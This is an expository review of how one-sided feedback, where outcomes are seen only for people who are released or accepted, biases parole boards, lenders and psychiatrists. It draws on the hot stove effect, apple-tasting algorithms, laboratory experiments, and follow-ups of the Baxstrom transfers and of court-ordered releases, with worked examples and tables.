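Researchers who study organizations call this pattern the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then will not jump even on a cold one, as Fujikawa recounts in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. The book chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of diners, who return to restaurants they like and avoid those where they had a poor experience. Someone who has one bad meal at a good restaurant may therefore never learn that it is good, while someone who has one good meal at a bad restaurant will go back and learn that it is bad.

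Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, studied individuals and organizations that repeat whatever has succeeded. They showed that such learners become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky or new ones. An organization can therefore look risk-averse even if nobody in it dislikes risk. The result depends on learners getting information about an option mainly by choosing it. A board that could see what happened when another state released similar people would be less prone to this bias.

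Denrell and March also found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but makes people more likely to persist with options that are in fact poor. In the parole example, suppose the board always released ten people from a group before judging it. It would then close only 7 percent of the safe groups instead of 35 percent. But it would also release ten people from every dangerous group, and an average of 3 would fail, compared with 1.2 among the first ten candidates if the board judged the group after every release.

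Some bias remains when a board releases fewer people instead of none. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved this for learners who choose an option less often when they think it is inferior. Suppose the safe group's true failure rate is 10 percent, and a board releases 10 people from it in the first year. If no more than one fails, the board releases 40 the next year. Otherwise, it releases 10 again. Boards that saw two or more failures in the first year will have an average estimate of about 17 percent after two years, because the second year adds too few cases to correct the first. Across all boards, the average estimate is 11 percent. This error is small and will shrink as releases continue, but a board that has stopped releasing people gets no new cases to correct its estimate.

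In a conference paper with the same title, Denrell reports that most learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule also underestimate an option's value. Most parole boards that learned this way would overestimate the risk of release.

### Apple tasting and the price of finding hidden errors

Computer scientists have studied one-sided feedback as the "apple tasting" problem since *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) analyzed it. A learner looks at apples one at a time and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner gets no feedback about the apples it discards. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the prediction of reoffending as another example, in which release corresponds to tasting.

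The original analysis assumes that some rule sorts every case perfectly and that the learner has to find it. The cases can arrive in any order, including the worst possible one. The method starts with an ordinary learning program that sees the outcome of every case, and which would make at most *M*₊ failed releases and *M*₋ needless detentions before it found the rule. Long and colleagues showed how to convert this program into one that learns from releases only. Over *T* cases, the expected number of mistakes is at most

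*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋).

The second term comes from the errors made in finding needless detentions. Suppose that whenever the program recommends detention, the board releases the person anyway with a small probability *q*. On average, the board then discovers one needless detention for every 1/*q* it makes, so it makes about *M*₋/*q* in total. The random releases cause at most *qT* extra failed releases. The sum of these two numbers is smallest, at 2√(*T* × *M*₋), when *q* = √(*M*₋/*T*).

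With 10,000 cases and *M*₋ = 4, the best *q* is 2 percent. The board would make up to about 200 needless detentions and 200 extra failed releases, compared with 4 needless detentions if it could see every outcome. If a failed release is four times as bad as a needless detention, the best *q* falls to 1 percent. The total number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of cases, so the average per case approaches zero.

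Raman and colleagues use two simple problems to show how one-sided the feedback is. If only one kind of prisoner is dangerous, a board can release everyone until the first failure reveals that kind, so it makes only one mistake. If only one kind is safe, a board that saw every outcome could detain everyone until its first mistake revealed the safe kind, and it would also make only one mistake. A board that learns only from releases has to find the safe kind by releasing prisoners as an experiment, and its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to √*T*.

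The assumption of a perfect rule is unrealistic for crime, since two people with identical files can behave differently. Raman and colleagues extended the theory to cases with noisy outcomes, which the original work had left open. They found that the expected number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best rule in a given set grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, provided the set isn't too complex. The learner's average performance therefore approaches that of the best rule, but even the best rule may be wrong about many people.

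A learner can also experiment without making random choices. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) built the first widely applicable learner of this kind and proved that, when a perfect rule exists, such a learner can succeed on any problem that a randomized one can. In ongoing research, *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) analyzes a learner that can choose which case to consider next, and *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* proposes methods that use a prediction's uncertainty to balance experiments against the losses they cause.

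### Parole as apple tasting

Ensign and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making with limited feedback*, applied these results to parole. In their model, a board either keeps or releases each inmate. It loses one point for keeping someone who would commit no crime and one point for releasing someone who does, and it learns the outcome only after a release. This is mathematically the same problem as apple tasting, so the same bound on mistakes applies. The resulting procedure releases everyone a classifier predicts to be safe. It also releases each of the others with a probability that falls as the classifier becomes more accurate.

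Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that random release may not be a tenable policy, and suggest that randomly assigning cases to judges could serve a similar purpose. If half of the judges would release a certain kind of defendant, random assignment gives that defendant a 50 percent chance of release, even though no judge decides at random. If the judges' data are combined, the stricter judges can then use the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges to correct their own beliefs.

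This substitute works only if judges disagree about every kind of case. The guarantee that Ensign and colleagues borrow requires an average chance of release close to one half, and they note that this may be far from true for convicted murderers. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, shuffling the cases produces no outcomes for that kind. A rule that all judges follow, such as a common cutoff on a risk score, could make this more likely by reducing disagreement.

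### Why a fixed threshold may never find its mistake

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, studied what happens when an institution repeatedly retrains a model and applies a fixed cutoff to its predictions. They assumed there are no unobservables.

They proved that if the first rule is stricter than the best one, and no update ever accepts a kind of person the previous rule refused, the institution will never reach the best rule. Many common training methods can update in this way, because they change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If a board releases only people at very low risk and they all succeed, the rule makes no errors on those data. The method then leaves the rule unchanged, even if the rule refuses thousands of other people who are below the best rule's risk threshold. The proof doesn't cover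 a model that extrapolates from its successes and begins releasing slightly riskier people.

Kilbertus and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulated bank that makes a profit if at least 70 percent of its loans are repaid. The bank began by lending only to applicants above a cutoff credit score, trained a model on 10,000 applicants, and then used the model to decide on new ones. When the initial cutoff was 650 or more, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model's decisions were almost useless, and collecting more data under the same cutoff didn't help. More lenient cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

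Lowering the starting cutoff only partly solves the problem, because any fixed cutoff leaves some people with no chance of acceptance. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that an institution can learn the best rule if every kind of person has some chance of acceptance, however small. It can then use inverse probability weighting, although very small chances make the estimates unreliable. The institution doesn't have to randomize every decision and can always accept people it already believes are safe. It could even replace random selection with a schedule, such as accepting every *n*th case.

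In the parole example, suppose the board releases 1 in 20 candidates from groups it has closed. If it closed the safe group after a failure on the first release, three successes in a row would bring the estimate down to 14.3 percent and reopen the group. The board would have to consider about 60 more candidates to get three outcomes, and there is a 73 percent chance that all three would be successes. If one fails, the board needs more time, but its estimate will approach the true rate of 10 percent as the experiments continue.

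### A threshold that falls after each failure

So far the release threshold has stayed the same while beliefs about risk have changed. Even a board that knew every candidate's risk exactly could become more cautious if each visible failure made it less willing to accept risk.

Suppose candidates' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 40 percent. The board starts with a threshold of 20 percent and lowers it by half a percentage point after each failed release. At first it releases half of the candidates, and their average risk is 10 percent, so about 5 of every 100 candidates go on to fail. If we treat the change as smooth, the threshold after *t* candidates is

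20 / (1 + *t*/800) percent.

| Candidates considered | Threshold | Releases per 100 | Failed releases per 100 | Needless detentions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50 | 5 | 35 |
| 800 | 10% | 25 | 1.3 | 56 |
| 2,400 | 5% | 13 | 0.3 | 68 |
| 5,600 | 2.5% | 6 | 0.1 | 74 |

The threshold falls more slowly as the board becomes stricter, because there are fewer failures to react to, but it never stops falling. In the board's records, failures drop from 5 to 0.1 per 100 candidates, which looks like a success. The records don't include needless detentions, which rise from 35 to 74 per 100. If a failed release is four times as bad as a needless detention, the board's initial threshold was right and every later change made things worse.

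### What stops the ratchet

A board can stop the threshold from falling indefinitely if it also responds to successes. Let *d* be the fall after each failure and *u* the rise after each success. The two movements balance when the failure rate among released people is

*u* / (*u* + *d*).

If a success raises the threshold by one ninth as much as a failure lowers it, the process settles at a failure rate of 10 percent, which corresponds to the original threshold of 20 percent. If a success raises it by only 1/49 as much, the process settles at a failure rate of 2 percent and a threshold of 4 percent. Where the process starts does not affect where it settles. If successes do not raise the threshold at all, the process can settle only at a failure rate of zero.

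So a board that reacts more strongly to failures than to successes will not necessarily keep getting stricter, because successes are much more common and small responses to them can add up. But the threshold where the board settles depends on how strongly it reacts to each outcome, and it would match the threshold justified by the harms of the two errors only by coincidence.

In the Beta(1, 9) model, the board already counts every success it sees, so counting successes can't reopen a closed group. The board needs new outcomes, which it could get by releasing some people at random. With a falling threshold, however, random release could backfire, because some of the people released would fail and the board would become stricter after each failure. To avoid this, the board would have to judge the experiment by its overall failure rate instead of reacting to individual cases.

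Outside pressure to release people can counteract either process. Prison crowding, budget cuts or a court order might force a board to release people from groups it had stopped releasing, which would correct its beliefs if it tracked the outcomes. In the falling-threshold model, pressure that raises the threshold by about 0.6 percentage points for every 100 candidates would hold the threshold at 10 percent. Holding it at 20 percent would take four times as much pressure, because a more lenient board sees more failures. The strength of these forces can be measured only from records of actual release rates.

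### When retraining makes a model too lenient

Learning only from released cases can make an institution too cautious or too lenient, depending on how the people it refuses differ from those it accepts.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied lenders that keep retraining a model on the people it accepted, in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In performative prediction, the model also changes the population it predicts, as when a lending decision affects someone's later credit score. They proved that even when the population doesn't change, one round of retraining on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the one trained on everybody as the set of possible models allows. The proof relies on a fixed cutoff, which gives some applicants no chance of acceptance.

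In their example, the lender is too cautious. All applicants would repay, but the lender accepts only one type, who make up 10 percent of applicants. Because everyone it accepts repays, retraining strengthens its preference for that type, and it keeps refusing the other 90 percent. A model trained on all applicants would have accepted everyone.

The opposite error can occur when officials have useful information that the model lacks. In the earlier example of the threatening letters, which only the board had read, 9 of the 50 people released failed, so the model estimated everyone's risk at 18 percent, when the true average was 30 percent. If the board begins to follow the model with a threshold of 20 percent, it will release the next 100 such prisoners, and about 30 will fail.

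These failures are visible, so retraining can correct the mistake. The combined data now contain 39 failures among 150 releases, or 26 percent, and the retrained model recommends detaining everyone of this kind, including the half who wrote no letter and have a risk of only 10 percent. The correction has therefore led to needless detentions that the original board mostly avoided.

The model can remain too lenient for much longer if the board keeps reading the letters and overriding it. The cautious overrides prevent the failures that would have revealed the model's mistake, so released prisoners continue to fail at a rate of 18 percent and each retraining seems to confirm the score.

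Valdrighi and colleagues propose training a model against the worst plausible outcomes for the applicants it rejects. They limit those outcomes by assuming that applicants with similar features have similar chances of repaying. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method performed almost as well as a model trained on every applicant's outcome. Adding accepted cases from earlier rounds to the training data made almost no difference for a model trained only on accepted applicants, because those cases came from the same selected part of the population.

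A lender can't use accepted cases alone to learn how quickly repayment chances vary among the people it refuses. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore estimated this from randomly accepted applicants. With 2,000 of them, the estimate was almost twice the true value, which made the assumed range of outcomes wider than necessary. But using the estimate instead of the true value barely affected the model's performance.

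## Laboratory experiments on learning from one-sided feedback

The boards in these models treat a missing outcome as missing, so their estimate of a group's risk doesn't change when they detain someone from it. Real people may instead overlook the missing outcome or assume they know what would have happened. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with volunteers who accept or reject a long series of cases and learn the results only of those they accept.

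### Why confidence survives poor judgment

In a 1978 article in *Psychological Review*, Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why few people doubt their own judgment, even though research had found that people predict badly, and in some clinical settings no better than chance. They proposed that an employer or admissions officer measures their own skill by how often the people they accept succeed. But that rate also depends on how many applicants would have succeeded anyway, how few are accepted, and how well those accepted are treated afterward.

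Suppose 80 percent of a parole board's 1,000 candidates would succeed if released, and the board picks 300 of them by lot. About 240 of the 300 will succeed, so the board will seem to be right four times out of five. A second board has some skill, with a correlation of 0.3 between its ratings and how candidates would behave. Only half of its candidates would succeed if released, and it releases the 30 percent it rates highest. About 64 percent of those released will succeed, so the board without skill has the better record. The first board would have to learn that the 700 people it detained would have succeeded just as often to discover its lack of skill. Good supervision after release could hide the problem further by preventing failures among the people it released.

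This explains why officials trust their decisions to release people. Their confidence in decisions to refuse release needs a further explanation, because a refusal produces no successes to count.

### Filling in the missing result

Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) proposed in *Constructivist Coding* that someone who gets no result remembers the case as if their prediction had come true. An employer who turns down an applicant, for example, would remember having correctly refused a bad one. In their experiment, selective feedback did not worsen people's performance on a simple decision task, contrary to a common concern. People had partly reconstructed their experience from general knowledge of the task, rather than only recording the outcomes they saw.

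Filling in results does little harm to someone who predicts well, because the imagined results are as accurate as the predictions. It could do a lot of harm to a parole board. In the earlier example, a board releases 300 of 1,000 candidates, and 60 of those released fail. If the board remembers all 700 detained people as failures, it will believe that 76 percent of candidates are dangerous, the highest rate consistent with the records. It will also believe that 940 of its 1,000 decisions were right. If 485 of the detentions were needless, only 455 of the decisions were right.

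The hypothesis would also change the model in which a board closes a safe group after one failure. If the board counts each detained person as a failure, its estimate of the group's risk rises from 18.2 to 57 percent after ten detentions. The board would then need 59 successes in a row to reopen the group, instead of three. It would become more cautious without any new failed release. This calculation gives an imagined failure as much weight as a real one, which may be too much.

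Later experiments gave the hypothesis only partial support. In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) had people judge cases from several cues, as an employer might judge applicants. They varied the share of cases worth accepting (20, 50 or 80 percent) and whether people saw every result or only the results of cases they accepted. People who saw every result performed better, but the difference was small after 300 practice cases. When 50 or 80 percent of the cases were worth accepting, people with one-sided feedback accepted fewer cases than people with full feedback. When only 20 percent were, they eventually accepted about as many, but took longer to reach that level. Computer simulations suggested that the results might reflect overconfidence about cases without feedback.

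In parole decisions, a case worth accepting is a prisoner who would succeed if released. If a fifth of candidates would fail, the closest match is the 80 percent condition, in which one-sided feedback made people more reluctant to accept. The experiment gives less reason to expect this effect when most candidates would fail.

Holzworth, Stewart and Mumpower (2018), in *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback*, found a clearer exception. Their participants decided which passengers to search, and learned whether a decision was right only if they searched. One-sided feedback led to fewer searches when moderate or high shares of passengers were worth searching, but to more searches when the share was 10 percent. The researchers describe this as a more exploratory strategy, and doubt that any single explanation covers all their results. Making the task less predictable worsened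 performance on every measure.

The two experiments show that one-sided feedback often makes people choose the informative option too rarely, not that it makes them cautious in general. In passenger screening, searching is both the informative option and the cautious one, so a person who searches too few passengers is too lenient. The informative option in parole is release, so a board that releases too few prisoners is too strict.

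### False beliefs that nobody tests

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, studied how people learn what to avoid. They used a computer game in which players come across imaginary beans that differ in shape and number of speckles. Good beans give energy and bad ones take it away, but a player has to eat a bean to find out which it is.

Players learned to recognize bad beans better than good ones, and false beliefs that a bean was bad outlasted false beliefs that it was good, as the hot stove effect predicts. When the game revealed the value of every bean, eaten or not, the difference in learning disappeared. This is good evidence that one-sided feedback caused the difference, even in a game with nothing serious at stake. Players also tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad when the beans resembled good and bad ones about equally. A board with the same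 tendency would extend its mistaken suspicion of one kind of prisoner to similar prisoners.

### Predicting crime with and without feedback

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues tested how feedback affects predictions about real defendants. They followed up an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which 400 online participants, told after each answer whether they were right, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to receive this feedback or not.

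The researchers recruited 645 people online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of offenders and estimated each offender's chance of being rearrested (or, in one dataset, sent back to prison). An estimate above 50 percent counted as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The researchers paid participants according to how close their estimates came to the actual outcomes, and overstating a risk reduced their pay as much on average as understating it by the same amount. For the group with feedback, the researchers counted only the last ten answers, to allow for learning.

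| Share predicted correctly | Any rearrest (48% were rearrested) | Violent rearrest (11% were rearrested) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' own statistical model | 68% | 89% |

Removing feedback barely changed accuracy when about half of the defendants were rearrested, but lowered it by 23 percentage points for violent crime, where rearrest was much rarer. Participants without feedback overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was. They were right only 60 percent of the time, which implies that they wrongly predicted a violent rearrest for between 29 and 40 of every 100 defendants. With feedback, the range was 6 to 17. Participants showed the same overestimation on two other datasets with low rates of reoffending (9 and 29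 percent).

Both kinds of error affected participants' pay equally, so fear of blame can't explain these results. People overestimated a rare danger even when they had nothing to gain from caution. But accuracy is a crude measure here, since predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would have been right 89 percent of the time, as often as COMPAS. Feedback mainly taught participants to predict rearrest less often. Lin and colleagues expect it would be harder to improve how well judges rank people by risk. In one dataset, the half of offenders whom participants without feedback considered riskiest included 58 percent of those who reoffended. A random half would have included 50 percent, and the half ranked riskiest using an established risk score included 74 percent.

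The experiment compared full feedback with none. One-sided feedback would probably have helped the participants less than full feedback did, because the errors that most needed correcting were false predictions of violence, and a board that keeps someone detained because of such a prediction never sees it disproved. Lin and colleagues suggest having judges record their estimates and later showing them how many of the people they rated as high risk reoffended. This remedy has the same limitation, because it works only for the high-risk people who are released.

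### Parole board members who were shown a score

When outcomes are missing, officials may not let statistics correct their pessimism. Monahan's *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, a monograph from the early 1980s, describes an experiment that Peter Hoffman and colleagues published in 1974. According to Monahan, decision-makers used statistical information to make their predictions less favorable but ignored it when it pointed to a good outcome.

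*The operational use of an experience table* (Hoffman, 1973), the original report, makes a weaker claim. It describes an experiment by the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a research organization, with the United States Board of Parole. For seven and a half months in 1971 and 1972, the researchers sorted real cases into groups by the last digit of the prisoner's identification number. In some cases, board members saw an "experience table", which gave the prisoner one point for each of 20 favorable facts and converted the total into a percentage chance of success on parole.

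On average, the table gave prisoners about a 70 percent chance of success. Members who hadn't seen it estimated 60.9 percent, and members who had seen it estimated 60.5 percent. Seeing the table did influence members, raising the correlation between their estimates and the table's from 0.53 to 0.74, but it didn't make them less pessimistic on average. The share of estimates that were lower than the table's rose from 73 to 80 percent. Hoffman concluded that members were "more reluctant" to revise an estimate upward than downward.

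The averages suggest that members took some account of good news. The average gap between a member's estimate and the table's was 17.3 points without the table and 12.5 with it. If these figures and the average estimates cover the same cases, excess pessimism accounted for about 13.7 points of the gap without the table and 11.0 with it, while excess optimism accounted for about 3.5 and 1.4. Excess pessimism would then have fallen by about a fifth and excess optimism by about three fifths.

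These numbers could also mean that members used the table in both directions to sort safer prisoners from riskier ones, but continued to rate everyone about ten points lower than the table did. That would reduce the scatter in their estimates, leave the average unchanged and increase the share of pessimistic estimates, which is what happened. To tell the two readings apart, the researchers would have needed each member's estimate for the same prisoner before and after seeing the table.

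The experiment also doesn't show that the members were wrong. NCCD built the table from 315 people who had been paroled, so the table included no outcomes for prisoners the board refused to release. If those prisoners were riskier than they looked on paper, an average estimate below the table's would have been reasonable.

Members also held prisoners longer in the experimental groups. In the figures below, immediate parole counts as zero months, and any other decision counts as the number of months until release or the board's next review.

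| Table shown | Members asked for their own risk estimate | Cases | Average months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 575 | 9.2 |
| No | Yes | 477 | 8.5 |
| Yes | No | 173 | 8.5 |
| No | No | 956 | 7.3 |

When members saw the table, prisoners with the best scores waited about half a month less than similar prisoners in the ordinary group. Those with middling scores waited 1.8 months longer, and those with the worst scores waited 3 months longer. But just asking members to estimate the risk lengthened the average wait by about as much as showing them the table alone. Thinking about risk may have made members stricter, regardless of the statistics. The researchers found no clear effect on whether the board granted parole at a given hearing.

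Other evidence is mixed. Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues (1973) reported in *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision Making*, a progress report from the same project, that experience tables had led to shorter waits in exploratory studies. Monahan also describes experiments by John Carroll in which the wording of a prediction mattered. People told the chance of success was 35, 55 or 75 percent treated 35 percent as worse than the others but did not distinguish between 55 and 75. They did respond to favorable news when the prediction was put in words such as "good". Some of the apparent resistance to good news may therefore come from difficulty interpreting percentages.

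### From volunteers to parole boards

Students and online participants can show how people handle missing results, but they work in much easier conditions than a parole board. After 300 practice cases, the participants with one-sided feedback in Stewart and colleagues' experiment had nearly caught up with those who had full feedback. A board that releases 20 prisoners of a certain kind each year and follows each for two years would need about 17 years to collect 300 outcomes. By then its members would have changed, and perhaps the prisoners would have too. The small final differences in some experiments are therefore weak evidence that a parole board would overcome one-sided feedback.

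Delay also distorts the feedback a board does get. If 100 people are released on the same day and 20 fail at an even pace over two years, the board will have seen 10 failures after one year but no completed successes. Laboratory participants learn of successes and failures equally fast.

Volunteers and board members also have different goals. An experimenter who sets the payoffs can tell when a volunteer accepts too few cases. A board may release few people because it considers failed releases much worse than needless detentions, or because it wants to punish, so a low release rate doesn't by itself show that it has misjudged the risk. Board members also have experience, full case files and colleagues to consult. Experience and consultation are unlikely to correct their overall pessimism, however, if the members have all learned from the same one-sided record. In the NCCD experiment, the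 table made pairs of members' risk estimates more similar but did not reduce the number of split votes.

The experiments are therefore better evidence about the direction of a board's errors than about their size. They make it plausible that a board would overestimate rare dangers and keep mistaken suspicions for a long time. They can't show how many people a real board needlessly detains, because estimating that number requires outcomes for prisoners whom officials wanted to keep in custody.

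## Follow-up of people released by court order or by lot

American courts have ordered the transfer or release of whole groups of patients whom psychiatrists considered dangerous, and in 1970 California chose by lot which prisoners to release six months early. By following these people, researchers could observe some of the outcomes that are normally missing because people stay detained.

### The Baxstrom patients

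In 1958, a New York court sentenced Johnnie Baxstrom to up to three years in prison for assault. The state later moved him to a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners and kept him there after his sentence ended in 1961, because psychiatrists thought he was too dangerous for an ordinary (civil) mental hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection, since other people facing commitment could have a jury trial. Baxstrom went free that May and died during epileptic seizures in June.

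After the ruling, New York moved 967 patients from its two secure hospitals to 18 civil ones, whose staff feared their arrival. The civil hospitals set up secure wards and gave staff judo training but rarely needed either, according to Monahan's review from the late 1970s, *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*.

*Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, a 1973 conference paper by Steadman, covers roughly the next four and a half years. Only 20 percent of the patients had any record of assaulting someone, even counting assaults that caused no injury. Fifteen percent of all patients did so in a civil hospital before their first release, and another 5 percent did so only later. Under 3 percent went back to a secure hospital. Steadman gives the number as 26 in this paper and 24 in another.

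The follow-up is direct evidence about the psychiatrists' decision that these patients needed maximum security instead of a civil hospital. Four out of five patients were not assaultive, and the civil hospitals could cope with nearly all the rest. The follow-up is weaker evidence about what the patients would have done if the state had simply let them go, because about half were still in civil hospitals four years after the transfers, according to *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972). By then, 27 percent were living in the community and 14 percent had died.

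Steadman found little sign that the patients who reached the community were the safest ones. Patients with a record of assault left the civil hospitals almost as often as the others. Release depended more on whether someone outside had kept up an interest in the patient. Later, however, the hospitals became more selective, and were less likely to release a patient again after a readmission that involved an assault.

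Steadman's team studied a sample of 246 patients in detail, and 121 of them spent time in the community, for an average of 28.5 months. Police arrested 21 of the 121, and courts convicted 9. Three of the convictions were for felonies, only one of which, a robbery, was violent.

Later writers have often confused these figures. *Risky Business* (2011) gives 20 percent as the share of patients who were reconvicted, when it is the share with any record of assault. Monahan's review describes 20 patients as arrested for violent crimes, but these were arrests for offenses of any kind.

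### Adding up the errors for 98 patients

Those 20 arrests come from a later analysis in which Steadman and Joseph Cocozza reexamined 98 of the released patients, probably fewer than 121 because they left out the women. They had become dissatisfied with arrests as a measure of danger. Half of the resulting convictions were for public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or vagrancy, while some patients had gone back to hospital after violence much like that for which police had arrested others. They therefore counted violent acts against other people that led to either an arrest or a return to hospital. Fourteen patients had committed such an act, of whom seven were arrested for it and the rest were only returned to hospital.

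Of the factors the researchers tried, being under 50 and scoring at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 15 best separated the violent patients from the rest. The scale covered juvenile record, past arrests, convictions for violence and the seriousness of the original offense.

| | Violent | Not violent | Share violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 with a score of 5 or more | 11 | 25 | 31% |
| All other patients | 3 | 59 | 5% |

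If the state had held the 36 patients in the first row, it would have prevented violence by 11 of the 14 violent patients, or about 80 percent. But it would also have held 25 people needlessly and released 3 patients who were violent. That makes 28 errors, compared with 14 if the state had released everyone. Steadman and Cocozza concluded that predicting no violence for every patient would produce the fewest errors, but they doubted that the public would accept this.

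Their count gives equal weight to a failed release and a needless detention. The table below shows how the comparison changes with other weights and adds the policy of holding all 98.

| | Hold nobody | Hold the 36 | Hold all 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed releases | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Needless detentions | 0 | 25 | 84 |
| Total errors | 14 | 28 | 84 |
| Harm if a failed release counts as 4 | 56 | 37 | 84 |
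| Harm if a failed release counts as 20 | 280 | 85 | 84 |

Holding the 36 becomes better than holding nobody once a failed release is about 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention. Many people would accept that ratio. Holding everyone, as New York did until the Supreme Court stopped it, becomes the best of the three policies only when a failed release is almost 20 times as bad. The patients had been detained in hospitals for the criminally insane for an average of 14 years.

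The rule for picking out the 36 riskier patients would probably do worse on new patients. Steadman and Cocozza chose the cutoffs of 50 years and 5 points after seeing which 20 of the 98 patients police had arrested. They then applied the same cutoffs to the 14 violent patients, but this was not an independent test because 7 of the 14 were among the 20 arrested. The 31 percent rate of violence in the riskier group is also imprecise. With only 36 patients in that group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 47 percent.

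### What the psychiatrists had got right

In the two years before the ruling, psychiatrists had approved the transfer of 359 other patients from the same secure hospitals to civil ones. Steadman compared these patients' first four years after transfer with those of the Baxstrom patients, whom the psychiatrists had not approved.

| | Approved by psychiatrists | Baxstrom patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded assault | 6% | 20% |
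| Released to the community | 36% | 49% |
| Rearrested, among those released | 12% | 17% |
| Average age at transfer (men) | 58 | 48 |

The Baxstrom patients allow a rare test of the assumption that detained people would behave like the people officials chose to release. An analyst who applied the approved group's 6 percent rate to the 967 Baxstrom patients would have expected about 58 of them to be assaultive, but about 193 were. The psychiatrists were right that the patients they held back were riskier as a group, and a model that left out their judgment would have predicted far too few assaultive patients.

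The approved patients were ten years older, had less serious criminal records and died at a higher rate, which left them less time to assault anyone. Age and record might account for the whole difference, so it doesn't show that the psychiatrists had seen something that was missing from the files. The psychiatrists set the threshold for release too high, since four out of five of the people they held back did nothing that would have justified detention.

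The average age of the Baxstrom patients also limits what their case can show about prisoners today. Steadman warned that they resembled long-term patients in old state hospitals more than the people then entering mental hospitals through the criminal courts, who were around 30. He also rejected the idea that his results meant secure hospitals should close. A parole board could reasonably use the Baxstrom results when considering a man of 55 who has been confined for many years, but they are a poor guide to a man of 25.

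### Releases against professional advice

Pennsylvania had a similar mass release after the federal case *Dixon* (1971), in which mentally disordered offenders successfully challenged their confinement. Monahan reports that researchers followed 438 of them for four years and found that 14 percent had injured someone or behaved in ways likely to do so. That is close to the figure for the 98 Baxstrom patients, which makes New York's experience less likely to have been a fluke. But Monahan gives no results for a comparison group in Pennsylvania, so we can't tell whether the psychiatrists there had picked out the more dangerous patients.

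Courts have also released people one at a time. At the Patuxent Institution in Maryland, courts freed 286 patients whose release the staff had opposed, and the staff recommended the release of 135 others. All had received at least three years of treatment. Within three years, 46 percent of those who left directly against advice had a new offense on their FBI record, as did 39 percent of those who first had a period of conditional release. The figure was 7 percent for patients who left with the staff's support and continued treatment as outpatients on parole.

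This gap is much too large to be chance, but some of it may be due to the help and supervision that only the recommended patients had. The measure also included offenses of every kind. If staff had called a patient dangerous and he later stole a car, the prediction would count as correct, so the share who turned out to be violent must have been lower than 46 percent, perhaps much lower.

Harry Kozol's team in Massachusetts used a stricter measure, serious assault. Of the 49 patients released against the team's advice, 34.7 percent committed one, compared with 8 percent of the 386 it recommended for release. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker had examined each patient, yet 32 of the 49 were not known to have seriously assaulted anyone.

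Steadman's objection about unequal time at liberty rests on the treated patients alone, who made up 82 of the 386 people in the recommended group and 18 of the 49 in the other. If everyone else was free for the whole follow-up of about 51 months, the average time at liberty was about 42 months for the recommended group and 40 for the other, and unequal time would explain almost none of the gap between them. Kozol's team didn't publish the figures needed to check this. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it is only weak evidence that the team had no skill.

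At both Patuxent and Massachusetts, judges who overruled the staff presumably did so where the evidence of danger looked thin. The patients who stayed locked up may therefore have been more dangerous than those who got out, in which case even 34.7 percent would understate the risk among all the patients the team wanted to hold. The Baxstrom transfers don't have this problem, because the state had to move the patients as a group.

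### Defendants whom psychiatrists had sorted in advance

From September 1971, New York required two psychiatrists to report whether each defendant found unfit to stand trial on a felony charge was dangerous. The law gave them little guidance because it defined a dangerous person, in effect, as one whose presence would be dangerous to the safety of others. The psychiatrists judged about 60 percent of the defendants dangerous.

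Cocozza and Steadman followed the defendants for three years. After release, police arrested 14 percent of the "dangerous" group for a violent crime and 16 percent of the others. For arrests of any kind, the figures were 49 and 54 percent. The psychiatrists seem to have had no skill at predicting violence in this study, and age can't explain the result, since these defendants were about 31 on average.

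However, the samples were small, with 96 people in one group and 70 in the other, so the results are compatible with a true rate of violent arrest up to 9 percentage points higher in the "dangerous" group. Selection could also have hidden a difference. The comparison covers only defendants who reached the community, and if hospitals kept the most worrying members of the "dangerous" group for longer, those who were released would look more like the other group.

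The next table shows the four comparisons. The last column gives the odds of failure among the people officials wanted to hold, divided by the odds among those they considered safe.

| Group | What counted as failure | Officials wanted to hold | Officials considered safe | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York transfers | Any assault | 20% | 6% | 3.9 |
| Patuxent | Any new offense | 39–46% | 7% | 8–11 |
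| Massachusetts | Serious assault | 35% | 8% | 6 |
| New York defendants | Arrest for violence | 14% | 16% | 0.8 |

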